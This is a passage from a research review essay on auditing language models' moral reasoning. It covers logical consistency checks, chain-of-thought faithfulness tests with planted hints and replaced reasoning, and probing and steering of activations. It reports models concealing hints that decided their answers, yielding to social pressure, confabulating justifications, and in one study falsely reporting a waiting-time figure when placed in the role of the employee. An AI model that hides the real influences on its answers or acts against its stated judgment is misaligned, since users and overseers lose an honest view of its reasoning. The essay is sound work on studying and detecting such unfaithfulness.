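Neither answer contains line 2. Llama wrote only that favouring the busy branches may compromise equal access, and several other answers in the study recommend giving every branch a minimum and the surplus to the busy ones. Line 4 drops two qualifications, "from a utilitarian perspective" and "could be considered". The formula printed in its place is ◇◇E, which has no permission operator. Line 1 is also doubtful, because a decision can be morally correct without being obligatory. If Llama meant only that funding the small branches is permissible, the two answers contain two permissions, which don't conflict even if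 the manager can't do both.

Nokhiz and colleagues don't mention using a solver or theorem prover. They argue for each verdict in prose, often after assuming that two differently defined predicates refer to the same thing. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is a premise, and they would have had to write it down to use a solver. A model finder such as Nitpick could have produced a situation in which all the formulas for the dementia case are true.

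### What the comparison missed

The formulas also missed some apparent reversals. When a virtue framing presented the lie to the mother as compassionate, GPT-OSS's answer recommended a truthful approach instead of outright deception. When another framing presented the lie as a lack of courage, its answer was that a compassionate lie can be morally justified. The results table shows no conflict between these answers. It also shows none for Llama in the employee scenario under virtue ethics, although the paper's worked example presents two of those answers as inconsistent.

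One pair that the researchers did count looks like a real contradiction. When the prompt argued for the children's wing, Llama called it questionable to put the dying children's wellbeing ahead of the lives that the clinic could save. But its answer to a prompt arguing for the clinic called funding the children's wing morally correct. Both answers opposed the prompt, as GPT-OSS's had, which is the opposite of giving in to social pressure.

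The plainest error in the hospital answers is treating pain relief for terminally ill children as saving their lives. One prompt states that the clinic saves 40 more lives than the children's wing, apparently by subtracting 10 from 50. GPT-OSS repeated the figure, and Llama wrote that the director would be saving the lives of ten children. An auditor could catch this error by checking each answer against the scenario, without comparing it to other answers.

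### Framings that change the question

The framings support different acts, although Nokhiz and colleagues describe them as differences in surface wording. One deontological prompt contains the objection that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another contains the objection that telling her the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect her. In both, the question "Is this morally correct?" follows the objection, so "this" most naturally refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second. A model that always favours the lie should answer yes to the first and no to the second.

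Some of the utilitarian framings even supply different facts. In the library scenario, one prompt states that small rural branches would gain far more from the money than city users would. Another states that an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total use of the library. A consistent utilitarian who believed each prompt in turn would recommend different budgets.

The prompts never named an ethical school, and the models didn't keep to one. GPT-OSS also referred to consequentialism, virtue ethics and care ethics when answering the deontological prompts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can apply a single theory consistently. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts match the theories only approximately and may contain unintended cues, that four scenarios is a small sample, and that translation into logic loses nuance. Each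 model also answered each prompt only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### Reasons that don't match the choice

A single answer can also be incoherent if its reasons support one act but it recommends another. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. LLM judges graded the reasoning on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale. Stages 1 and 2 are about avoiding punishment and serving oneself, Stages 3 and 4 about social expectations and rules, and Stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles and universal ethics.

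The judges placed 86% of the responses at Stages 5 and 6. Kasat and colleagues put the figure for people at about 20%, with half at Stage 4. They suspect that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, though they say their evidence is only correlational. They also concede that the highest stages closely resemble what such training rewards. The three judges gave similar average grades, but this doesn't show that they agreed on individual responses, and no human graders checked their work.

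The researchers then compared the stage of each model's reasons with the choice it made. For most models the two were broadly related, with an overall Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. They call this "moral decoupling" and describe it as a failure of logical coherence. It was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

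The difficulty is that Kohlberg's stages describe the reasons for an act, not the act itself. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. One person might say he should, because a life matters more than property. Another might say he shouldn't, because other patients have an equal claim to the drug. Both appeal to a general principle, and neither choice contradicts the reason given for it.

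The paper's charts label breaking a rule as the "principled" choice. In the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth, nearly all the models followed the rule. A model that tells the patient the truth out of respect for her autonomy has a principled reason that fits its choice, but under this coding the choice looks less advanced than the reason.

Cramér's V can't show whether the models' reasons support their choices, because it measures only how well one category predicts another. If every model that praised the right to life had let Heinz's wife die, the association would still be strong. The main table also conflicts with a chart of individual models. The table puts 10% of all responses at Stage 4, but the chart shows Stage 4 responses from only two of the 13 models, at about 11% each, which would come to less than 2% overall.

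A logic checker could test for decoupling without grading acts. Suppose a model writes that saving a life always outweighs property rights, that stealing the drug is the only way Heinz can save his wife, and that he ought not to steal it. With a premise or two to connect "outweighs" to "ought", a solver could derive that he ought to steal it, which contradicts the model's conclusion. I would trust a count of such contradictions much more than a comparison of stages.

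### When should an answer change?

Kasat and colleagues also found that a model's reasoning received almost the same grade on every dilemma, which they treat as evidence that the models weren't responding to the problem. Their charts give some reason to doubt this, because nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley problem but followed it in the doctor's case.

So one study faults models for giving different answers and the other faults them for giving similar ones. Either can be a fault, depending on whether the difference between the questions matters morally. Suppose a model forbids act a in one case and permits act b in another. These verdicts don't contradict each other until we add two premises:

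1. Forbidden(a)
2. ¬Forbidden(b)
3. Alike(a, b), meaning that a and b have no morally relevant difference
4. ∀x∀y(Alike(x, y) → (Forbidden(x) ↔ Forbidden(y)))

Few people would deny line 4. Disputes are nearly always about line 3, and no solver can resolve them, because deciding which differences are relevant is a moral judgment.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define consistency in general terms as a rule that if two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must be related in a corresponding way. For example, a model's answers to two paraphrases of a prompt should agree. If one prompt adds a relevant fact, the answer may have to change, in which case a model that gives the same answer to both prompts is inconsistent.

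An experiment that changes one feature of a case at a time makes the dispute about relevance easier to see. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which a model could keep a moral rule or break it. They also wrote up to three variants of each dilemma: one that spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, one that described the victims' suffering vividly, and one that replaced strangers with family or friends. Each model answered every version 60 times, with the question worded in three ways and the options in both orders. Averaging over these answers removes much of the effect of wording and chance. Nokhiz and colleagues couldn't do this because they had only one answer per prompt.

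Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, answers shifted in the same direction, by 12.2 points when the people at risk were close to the decision-maker, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for stated benefits. On average, the stated benefits changed the models' answers most.

Whether these shifts are justified depends on the variant and on one's moral views. Someone who would refuse to smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child, and many people think parents have special duties that make this right. A strict utilitarian would call the difference bias. Adding "terrified screams" to a description doesn't change the outcome, so a shift in response seems harder to defend, unless the screams show how bad the suffering is. Stated benefits should affect the answer if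 they give the model new information, but not if it could already have inferred them. Similar shifts in people don't show that the models' shifts are justified, because people can be biased in the same way.

An auditor can avoid some of this dispute by testing the model's own explanation on a new case, like the premise added for the feverish patient. Suppose the model advises telling Ana her test result but not telling another patient, Ben, because Ben had asked not to know. If it advises telling a third patient who also asked not to know, and can't point to any further difference, it contradicts its own explanation, regardless of which differences the auditor considers relevant.

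### What is consistency worth?

Nokhiz and colleagues argue that coherence comes before alignment, because a model that can't keep to its own principles has no stable values to align. Their argument has some merit. If a model permits the lie to the mother in one conversation and forbids it in the next, with nothing relevant changed, users get arbitrary advice and no list of principles will describe the model accurately.

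Consistent principles can still be bad ones. A model could apply the principle "Only the interests of my own country's citizens matter" to every question without contradicting itself. It would pass every check in this section while giving terrible advice about how to treat foreigners.

A model can also avoid contradiction by not committing to a position. In Nokhiz and colleagues' study, Mistral had the fewest conflicts, 4 of 36 pairs compared with 10 for Llama. Many of Mistral's answers end by saying that the matter depends on one's values. Training that rewarded only consistency could encourage such noncommittal answers. Pres and colleagues favour training models for consistency, but say that it needs a second objective to prevent trivial solutions. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with their users.

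Removing a real contradiction can even make things worse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery but helps him anyway. An auditor would correctly report that Huck's principles and his choice don't match, but Huck could become consistent by turning Jim in.

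## Behavioural tests of whether stated reasons drive the decision

Comparing a model's answers can show that they are inconsistent, but not whether the reasons stated in an answer helped produce its verdict. Researchers test for this, which is called causal faithfulness, by changing the model's input or the reasoning itself and seeing whether the answer changes.

Suppose a model has argued that the user shouldn't tell Ana her test result because it would distress her. Researchers could test this argument in three ways:

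- Add a hint. They ask the question with and without a remark that the user is dreading the conversation. If the remark changes the verdict, the reasoning should mention it.
- Change the reasoning. They cut the lines about distress, put a mistake in them, or replace them with an argument for telling Ana, and have the model answer from there. If the verdict stays the same, it probably didn't depend on those lines.
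- Change the decisive factor. They alter the story so that Ana will take the news calmly. If her distress settled the matter, the verdict should change.

Each test has a limitation. A hint test covers only the influence the researchers thought to plant. A model may reach the same verdict after its written argument is edited because it can follow the original argument without writing it down. And if the verdict stays the same when Ana is calm, the model may have had a second sufficient reason that it didn't state, in which case its text was incomplete but not false.

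Hints are also harder to choose in moral cases. The user's dread is arguably a small reason against the conversation, so a model can give it some weight without making a moral mistake, but it is at fault for not telling the reader that it did.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Much of this work goes back to 2023. That year, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, and models followed the cues without mentioning them, as Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. They found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

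Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning was often unfaithful even on ordinary prompts without planted hints.

Young repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 academic questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with six different hints, all favouring the same wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor believed that option was right, and in another, the model had supposedly chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in each case.

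The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it only weakly. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double Chen and colleagues' figure. Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was probably more lenient, so the difference doesn't show progress.

The judging method greatly affects how often acknowledgements are found. Young used a second method that searched the reasoning for phrases suggesting an acknowledgement, then passed the unclear cases to three LLM judges. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement.

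| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by more than 43 points when the hint is the professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any mention of what the professor believed, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without making clear that the professor's view had decided the answer. An auditor of moral advice would face the same problem with a sentence like "I understand that you're dreading this conversation", which mentions the user's dread but not its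 influence on the advice.

By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models acknowledged the two hints involving social pressure least often. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If moral advice follows the same pattern, a model may readily report an improper instruction but omit a user's obvious wish to hear a particular answer.

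Young found an even larger gap between the reasoning and the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement of the influence, compared with only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers to multiple-choice questions may be too short to include it. Either way, an auditor who checks only the justification in the final answer will miss most of these influences.

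The experiment may also have overcounted the hint's influence. Young ran each question once without a hint and counted any switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint. A model that was unsure between two options might switch for some other reason, and leaving the hint out of its reasoning would then be accurate. Running each question many times with and without the hint would show how often that happens.

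### Replacing the reasoning in moral dilemmas

*MOREBENCH* (2025) applies the editing test to ethics. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas with criteria for good reasoning, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts also wrote arguments of about 500 words for each of the two possible actions. The researchers first let three models reason and choose for themselves. They then replaced each model's reasoning with an expert's argument and had the model choose again, averaging the results over five trials.

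When the expert argued for the action the model had already chosen, the choice changed only 2.0% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B, 9.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.3% for the third model. When the expert argued for the other action, the choice changed 80.7%, 92.3% and 84.0% of the time, respectively. The third model is Qwen-30B in the text but GPT-5-mini in the results table. The table is probably wrong, because the researchers describe all three models as open-weight, and outsiders can't normally replace a closed model's hidden reasoning. The text also gives the DeepSeek-R1 figure as 9.3% rather than the table's 9.6%.

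The results show that the text in the reasoning slot strongly influences the choice. The agreeing arguments are a useful control because they show that the models weren't just reacting to an unfamiliar writing style. The researchers also conclude that the models' chain of thought is "likely faithful" in these dilemmas, but that doesn't follow from these results.

A formula that Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use to separate two stages of reasoning helps to explain why. With Q for the question, R for the reasoning and A for the answer:

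- P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the model writes this reasoning after reading the question. The second is the probability that it then gives this answer. Replacing the reasoning tests only the second factor, but a hint can affect the answer by changing the first.

Suppose a model always follows its own reasoning, so that replacing the reasoning with an argument for the other side would reverse the verdict every time. The reasoning could still omit something that shaped it. If the model argues for telling Ana in 90% of runs without the remark about the user's dread, but in only 20% with it, the remark has a large effect, yet the reasoning may never mention it. The expert arguments can't reveal this kind of omission because the models didn't write them.

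Wan and colleagues found signs of such an effect in small models. On common-sense questions, the more confident Mistral-7B was in an answer before it wrote any reasoning, the more likely its reasoning was to support that answer.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted hints and measured the probability of the final answer after each step of the reasoning. In two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, reasoning that never acknowledged the hint often still led the model towards the hinted answer. QwQ-32B's reasoning sometimes acknowledged the hint but seemed to have little effect on the answer, since the hinted answer was already highly probable before the reasoning began and stayed that way.

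Each of the experts' arguments supported one of the two actions, so a model could also have copied the conclusion without using the reasons. *RFEval* (2026), a more general test that replaces models' reasoning, tries to prevent this with instructions that forbid the replacement from stating the final answer or using phrases such as "therefore" and "hence". Another good control would be the weak arguments that the experts wrote for the same 30 dilemmas. If those changed the choice as often as the strong ones, the models were probably following the conclusion.

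In 8% to 19% of the trials with an opposing argument, the model kept its original choice, so something other than the text it was given must have determined that choice.

*MOREBENCH* also shows that final answers contain considerations that the reasoning lacks. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning met 48.9% of the experts' criteria for identifying what matters in a dilemma, and its final answers met 71.2%. The model may have used the extra considerations without stating them in its reasoning, or it may have added them to make the answer more complete. A logic checker that examined the final answer would treat the extra considerations like any other premise.

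### Changing the factor that the reasoning called decisive

Reasoning that names a decisive factor implies a prediction about how the model will decide other cases. Pres and colleagues regard agreement between a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself as another form of consistency. A statement such as "I would refuse this request but not that one" is easy to check by making both requests.

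*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a separate simulator, which reads the model's reasoning about one question and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different one. The second question might add evidence, remove a hint or change what the user has revealed. If the reasoning left out something important, the prediction should often be wrong.

A correct prediction is weaker evidence, because anyone could guess without reading the model's reasoning that it will advise telling a patient who is calm and has asked to know. The test therefore needs a comparison with a simulator that sees only the questions. One of the project's prompts includes a warning that the model is taking a faithfulness test and should leave out nothing important, so good results with that prompt might not carry over to ordinary conversations.

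The variants that Sauter and Schirmer wrote for their 302 dilemmas would suit this kind of test. When they replaced strangers with family or friends, most models became more willing to break a moral rule. An auditor could take the cases where the choice changed and count how often the reasoning mentions the relationship. Reasoning that cites only the number of people helped, which is the same in both versions, omits the factor that changed the choice.

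### When pressure becomes a premise

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, examined what models write when misleading pressure sways their answers. They tested nine models on two-option questions, with moral questions from the ETHICS collection and factual questions from two other sets. Before each question, they added a note claiming that experts, or most respondents, had chosen a particular option, without giving any reason why it was right. In one version of the experiment, the models had to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering.

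The researchers sampled 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model answered correctly without the note but incorrectly with it. GPT-4o-mini sorted them into four groups. The last column of the table lists what a logic checker could be expected to find in each group.

| What the reasoning does | Moral | Factual | What a logic check could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works the pressure into the argument | 81.6% | 62.8% | Often a missing premise; nothing if the argument is valid |
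| Reaches the right conclusion, then gives the other answer | 16.0% | 34.8% | A contradiction |
| Misstates a fact or the question | 1.6% | 1.2% | Nothing, unless another source supplies the facts |
| Cites the note as its only reason | 0.8% | 1.2% | A missing premise: that the experts or the majority are right |

Cases in the second row are easy to catch. In one factual example, the model's stated reasoning was that turning up the volume changes a sound's amplitude, not its frequency, so option B was incorrect, but its answer was option B. A solver that translated both statements would find the contradiction.

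The published moral example from the first row is harder. The model wrote that staying up late to help your boss is commonly accepted in professional settings, which suggests that it is morally acceptable. With s for staying up late, the argument is:

- CommonlyAccepted(s)
- Therefore: Permissible(s)

This argument has a countermodel, because something can be commonly accepted and still wrong, so a strict audit would report a missing premise. A checker that repairs arguments would add one, such as ∀a(CommonlyAccepted(a) → Permissible(a)), and the argument would then pass. It would also pass, without repair, if the model had written that premise itself. Either way, the checker would not detect that a note about majority opinion had come before the question. The rare cases in the last row are easier to audit, because the reasoning accurately describes what happened, even though it is a poor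 argument.

The classification has its own weakness, because a model might write that something is commonly accepted even without a note about what most people think. To show that the note caused the sentence, the researchers would need to compare the reasoning with what the same model writes without the note.

The moral results also depend on labels that the models matched only about as often as guessing would. Without any pressure, the nine models chose the labelled answer to moral questions 50.3% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 48.6% of the time. Kim and Flanigan take this as a sign that models lack a stable reference point in ethics. But when a model as capable as GPT-4o does no better than chance, there may be a problem with the labels or with the way the researchers turned the scenarios into two-option questions. Many of the "right" answers that models abandoned may have been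 lucky guesses, so the models may have had no firm judgment for the pressure to overturn.

Guessing makes another result hard to interpret. When the models wrote reasoning first, they switched to a wrong answer after a misleading note in 50.7% of the moral cases they had originally got right, up from 37.1% without reasoning. After a helpful note, they switched to the right answer in 51.0% of the cases they had originally got wrong, up from 36.8%. A model that tossed a coin each time would switch about 50% of the time in both directions without any note, and the paper gives no figures for reasoning without a note. The notes certainly had some effect, since stronger wording changed more answers and one small model followed misleading notes 90.7% of the time. But some of the 500 pieces of reasoning may come from answers that changed by chance.

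The models were old by late 2026 standards, and a limit of one or two sentences leaves little room to assess a note. But GPT-4o did worse with more room. On moral questions with a note citing experts, it switched away from about 10% of its right answers when it answered without reasoning, 32% with short reasoning and 56% with no limit on length.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a task without hints, where a model had to stay faithful to a source document. When a Claude Sonnet model's answer conflicted with the document, the model argued in 65.1% of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without discussing the matter. The models almost never reasoned their way to the faithful answer and then abandoned it. A contradiction check reliably catches only that last pattern, so it would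 have found very little here.

### Acting against a stated judgment

A model can also state a sound moral judgment in one conversation and act against it in another. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested for this with 248 scenarios. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. In one conversation, the model had to decide which figure Dana should report and could reason before answering. In another, it was told "You are Dana" and had to choose from the same options with a single letter.

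OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. In Dana's position, it reported 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

Each scenario also had a version without the temptation. In 19% of the scenarios where the pressure had some influence on OLMo-3, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong. This fell to 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the temptation, though the uncertainty range for the difference extends down to zero. By a more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model gave to each option, the effect of the temptation was 5.4 percentage points, with a range of 2.1 to 8.6.

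Not all models show the gap. On a wider set of scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B showed it too, but Tulu 3, which other developers trained from the same base model, did not. Neither did Qwen2.5-7B, nor GPT-OSS-20B when it had to answer without reasoning. Whether a model acts on its judgment therefore seems to depend on how its developers trained it after pretraining.

These results limit what an audit can establish. OLMo-3's argument that Dana should report the true figure could pass every logical check and match its formulas perfectly, yet still poorly predict what the model would do in her job. The results don't show the model writing out reasons and then ignoring them, because it reasoned before judging but not before acting.

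Reblitz-Richardson then had the models reason about what was at stake before acting. In a control version, they instead wrote a neutral restatement of the situation with the same length limit. Compared with the control, reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the wrong action by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 35.0 in Llama-3.1. This is better evidence than the *MOREBENCH* experiment provided that a model's own reasons can affect its choices, because the models wrote the text themselves and the control rules out an effect of length alone. About a third of the effect in OLMo-3 came from just naming the moral rule involved.

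Reasoning didn't always lead to kinder choices. In another 264 scenarios, following an approval procedure would let someone come to harm, while openly departing from it would prevent the harm without benefiting the agent. GPT-OSS-20B chose to depart from the procedure in 54% of these cases without reasoning and in 25% with it. In the 44 cases where reasoning switched its choice directly between departing from the procedure and following it, 42 switched to following it. Reasoning clearly affected the model's choices, but many readers would prefer the ones it made without reasoning.

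### Does a moral judgment need written reasoning?

One objection to the hint tests is that they are too easy. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, so it is unsurprising that its reasoning doesn't mention the professor. Written reasoning should reveal more when the model can't do the task without it. If a model can't multiply two long numbers in one step, it has to write down intermediate results, and changing one of them will change the answer. Someone reading that text sees at least part of the actual calculation. The text can be incomplete, as long as the model can't leave out the parts it needs.

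Most moral questions don't seem to require a model to write out its reasoning. All the models in Kim and Flanigan's and Reblitz-Richardson's experiments could choose an option without writing any. In mathematics, we can tell that a model needs to reason if it gets the answer wrong when it doesn't. Most moral questions have no answer key, so there is no equivalent test for them.

Experiments on related subjects suggest that models often don't much need written reasoning to reach their answers. In Wan and colleagues' tests, written reasoning raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy on algebra problems from 24.4% to 52.8%, but on questions about social situations the three models tested gained between 0.2 and 10.1 percentage points. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests on common sense, law-school reasoning and science, ordinary chat models changed their first answer after reasoning in 25% of cases, and models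 trained specifically to reason did so in 24%. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, however, changed their answer in 65% of cases. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is a rationalization, because the model may have considered an alternative and rejected it.

Even when a model can reach a moral verdict without reasoning, reasoning can still change the verdict. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 trolley problems about a self-driving car that can save only one of two groups. They asked the models for their reasoning either before or after the decision. When the groups differed in size, the models scored 0.79 if they reasoned first and 0.64 if they decided first, on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group.

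Explanations written after the decision also relied more on outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, even though those decisions saved fewer people, while reasoning written before the decision relied more on duties and fairness. Samway and colleagues found that reasons written beforehand predicted a model's choices better, though they stress that this is only a correlation. Text written after a decision can't have caused it, but it might still describe what did. An auditor needs to know whether the reasons or the verdict came first, because a justification that a user requests after the verdict may differ from the reasoning the model would have written before it.

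The *MOREBENCH* experiment can't show whether the models needed their reasoning to make their choices, because it didn't test them with the reasoning left blank. If they had made the same choices that way, their own reasoning would have been unnecessary, even though replacing it influenced what they chose.

Some moral problems require a model to write out intermediate steps. To divide a library budget fairly among 20 branches, it has to calculate what each would gain. To apply a long code of conduct, it may have to work through a series of exceptions. The written steps are likely to show how the model handled the numbers or the rules. They may show much less about why it gave small branches extra weight, because it can adopt that premise in a single sentence, and a user's hint could have prompted it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) warns that a monitor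 can fail even when the model needs the written reasoning to solve the problem.

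## Evidence from inside the model

If a model can reach a moral verdict without writing out its reasoning, the verdict may be detectable in its internal state before it writes any reasoning. Researchers look for the verdict with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word).

Researchers could build a simple probe for cases like Ana's by asking a model many questions about whether to tell someone bad news and recording its activations just before it starts to reason. They would average the activations from the runs that ended in "tell", do the same for those that ended in "don't tell", and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction in the space of activations. The more closely the activations for a new question point in that direction, the more confidently the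 probe predicts "tell". If the probe predicts well on questions it wasn't trained on, the activations contained information about the answer before the model had written any reasons.

### Detecting the influence of a hint

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) uses probes to detect when a hint changes a model's answer and the reasoning justifies the new answer without mentioning the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering academic knowledge, algebra, school science and common sense. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag marking one option as correct.

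The researchers compared each model's answers with and without the hint. They labelled a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it chose that option either way, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. These labels don't depend on which answer is right, so the same method could work for moral questions.

The main test was to tell motivated responses from aligned ones, which end in the same answer. For comparison, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, received the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the hint had determined the answer. Probes using only activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Probes using activations from the end of the reasoning did better, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. The paper plots these comparisons without listing the scores. For the harder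 test of picking out motivated responses from all the others before any reasoning, it reports an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5.

The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples of the same hint and the same kind of question, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the hint. A stronger monitor might also have done better. Still, the activations contained a usable sign of the hint's influence, even though most of the responses never mentioned it.

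Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen, with an expert's hint on academic questions, probe accuracy at one middle layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (25%) in the middle and 95% near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint remained in the prompt throughout, so the dip doesn't mean that the model had lost it. The late rise seems to reflect more than the coming answer, because probes could usually identify the hinted option at the end even when the model had chosen a different one.

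Models resisted the hints most often in algebra and followed them more often on common-sense questions. Moral questions usually constrain the answer less than algebra does, so hints may also influence moral answers more, but the study included no moral questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin also didn't test whether the activations used by their probes affect the answer.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning

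In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran such a test on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They asked the models four kinds of yes-or-no question, including whether an action is socially acceptable. They built probes by subtracting averages, as in the example about bad news, and applied them at the last token before the reasoning. They also replaced the reasoning behind 50 correct answers per model and task, first with an ellipsis and then with a misleading version. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

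| Questions | AUROC of the early probe | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On social acceptability, the early activations predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the answers hardly depended on the models' written reasoning. The experts' opposing arguments in *MOREBENCH* changed more than 80% of choices, but misleading reasoning changed far fewer of these social acceptability answers. One likely reason is that many of the social questions are easy, such as whether "keeping things clean" is acceptable, whereas a dilemma has arguments on each side.

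Cox and colleagues used steering to test whether the early signal affects the answer. As the model wrote, they added the probe's direction to its activations, pushing correct "yes" answers towards "no" and correct "no" answers towards "yes". As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to the probe's. They needed this control because a hard enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which changes about half of all yes-or-no answers. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random one, most clearly in the two largest models.

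This is good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but weaker evidence that an early decision does. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they kept pushing the model along the direction while it wrote its final answer, so they may have influenced that answer directly.

The steered models still wrote reasons for their answers. A small Qwen model had originally judged "telling on people" inappropriate. After steering, it wrote that telling on people, "also known as whistleblowing", is commendable because it protects others, and judged it appropriate. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, a false premise with a conclusion that follows from it. Given a premise linking "commendable" to "appropriate", a logic checker would accept the argument, because the error is in the premise that tattling is whistleblowing. In another case, a steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit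 and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest, a contradiction that a checker would catch.

In a sample of 200 steered responses, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as confabulations, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, 108 as having both faults, and five as sound. By its count, the conclusion didn't follow in 148, and a validity check would have missed about a quarter of the responses. Such a check would probably miss a larger share of rationalizations that arise naturally, because strong steering damages a model's reasoning and so makes logical faults more common.

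A model can also settle on an answer early and then give its actual reasons. It might decide on silence because telling Ana would distress her, and then give that as its reason. An early-answer probe can't tell this case from a post-hoc rationalization, because it doesn't show what settled the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes come closer to showing what did, because their labels depend on whether a particular hint changed the answer.

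Early answers may matter less in models trained to reason at length. In GPT-OSS-20B, Cox and colleagues' probes were less accurate on three of the four tasks, and steering had almost no effect beyond the control. But in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found strong early signals in two other reasoning models deciding whether to use a software tool. Before the models began reasoning, probes predicted their decisions with an AUROC above 0.9. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and which way the researchers steered. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

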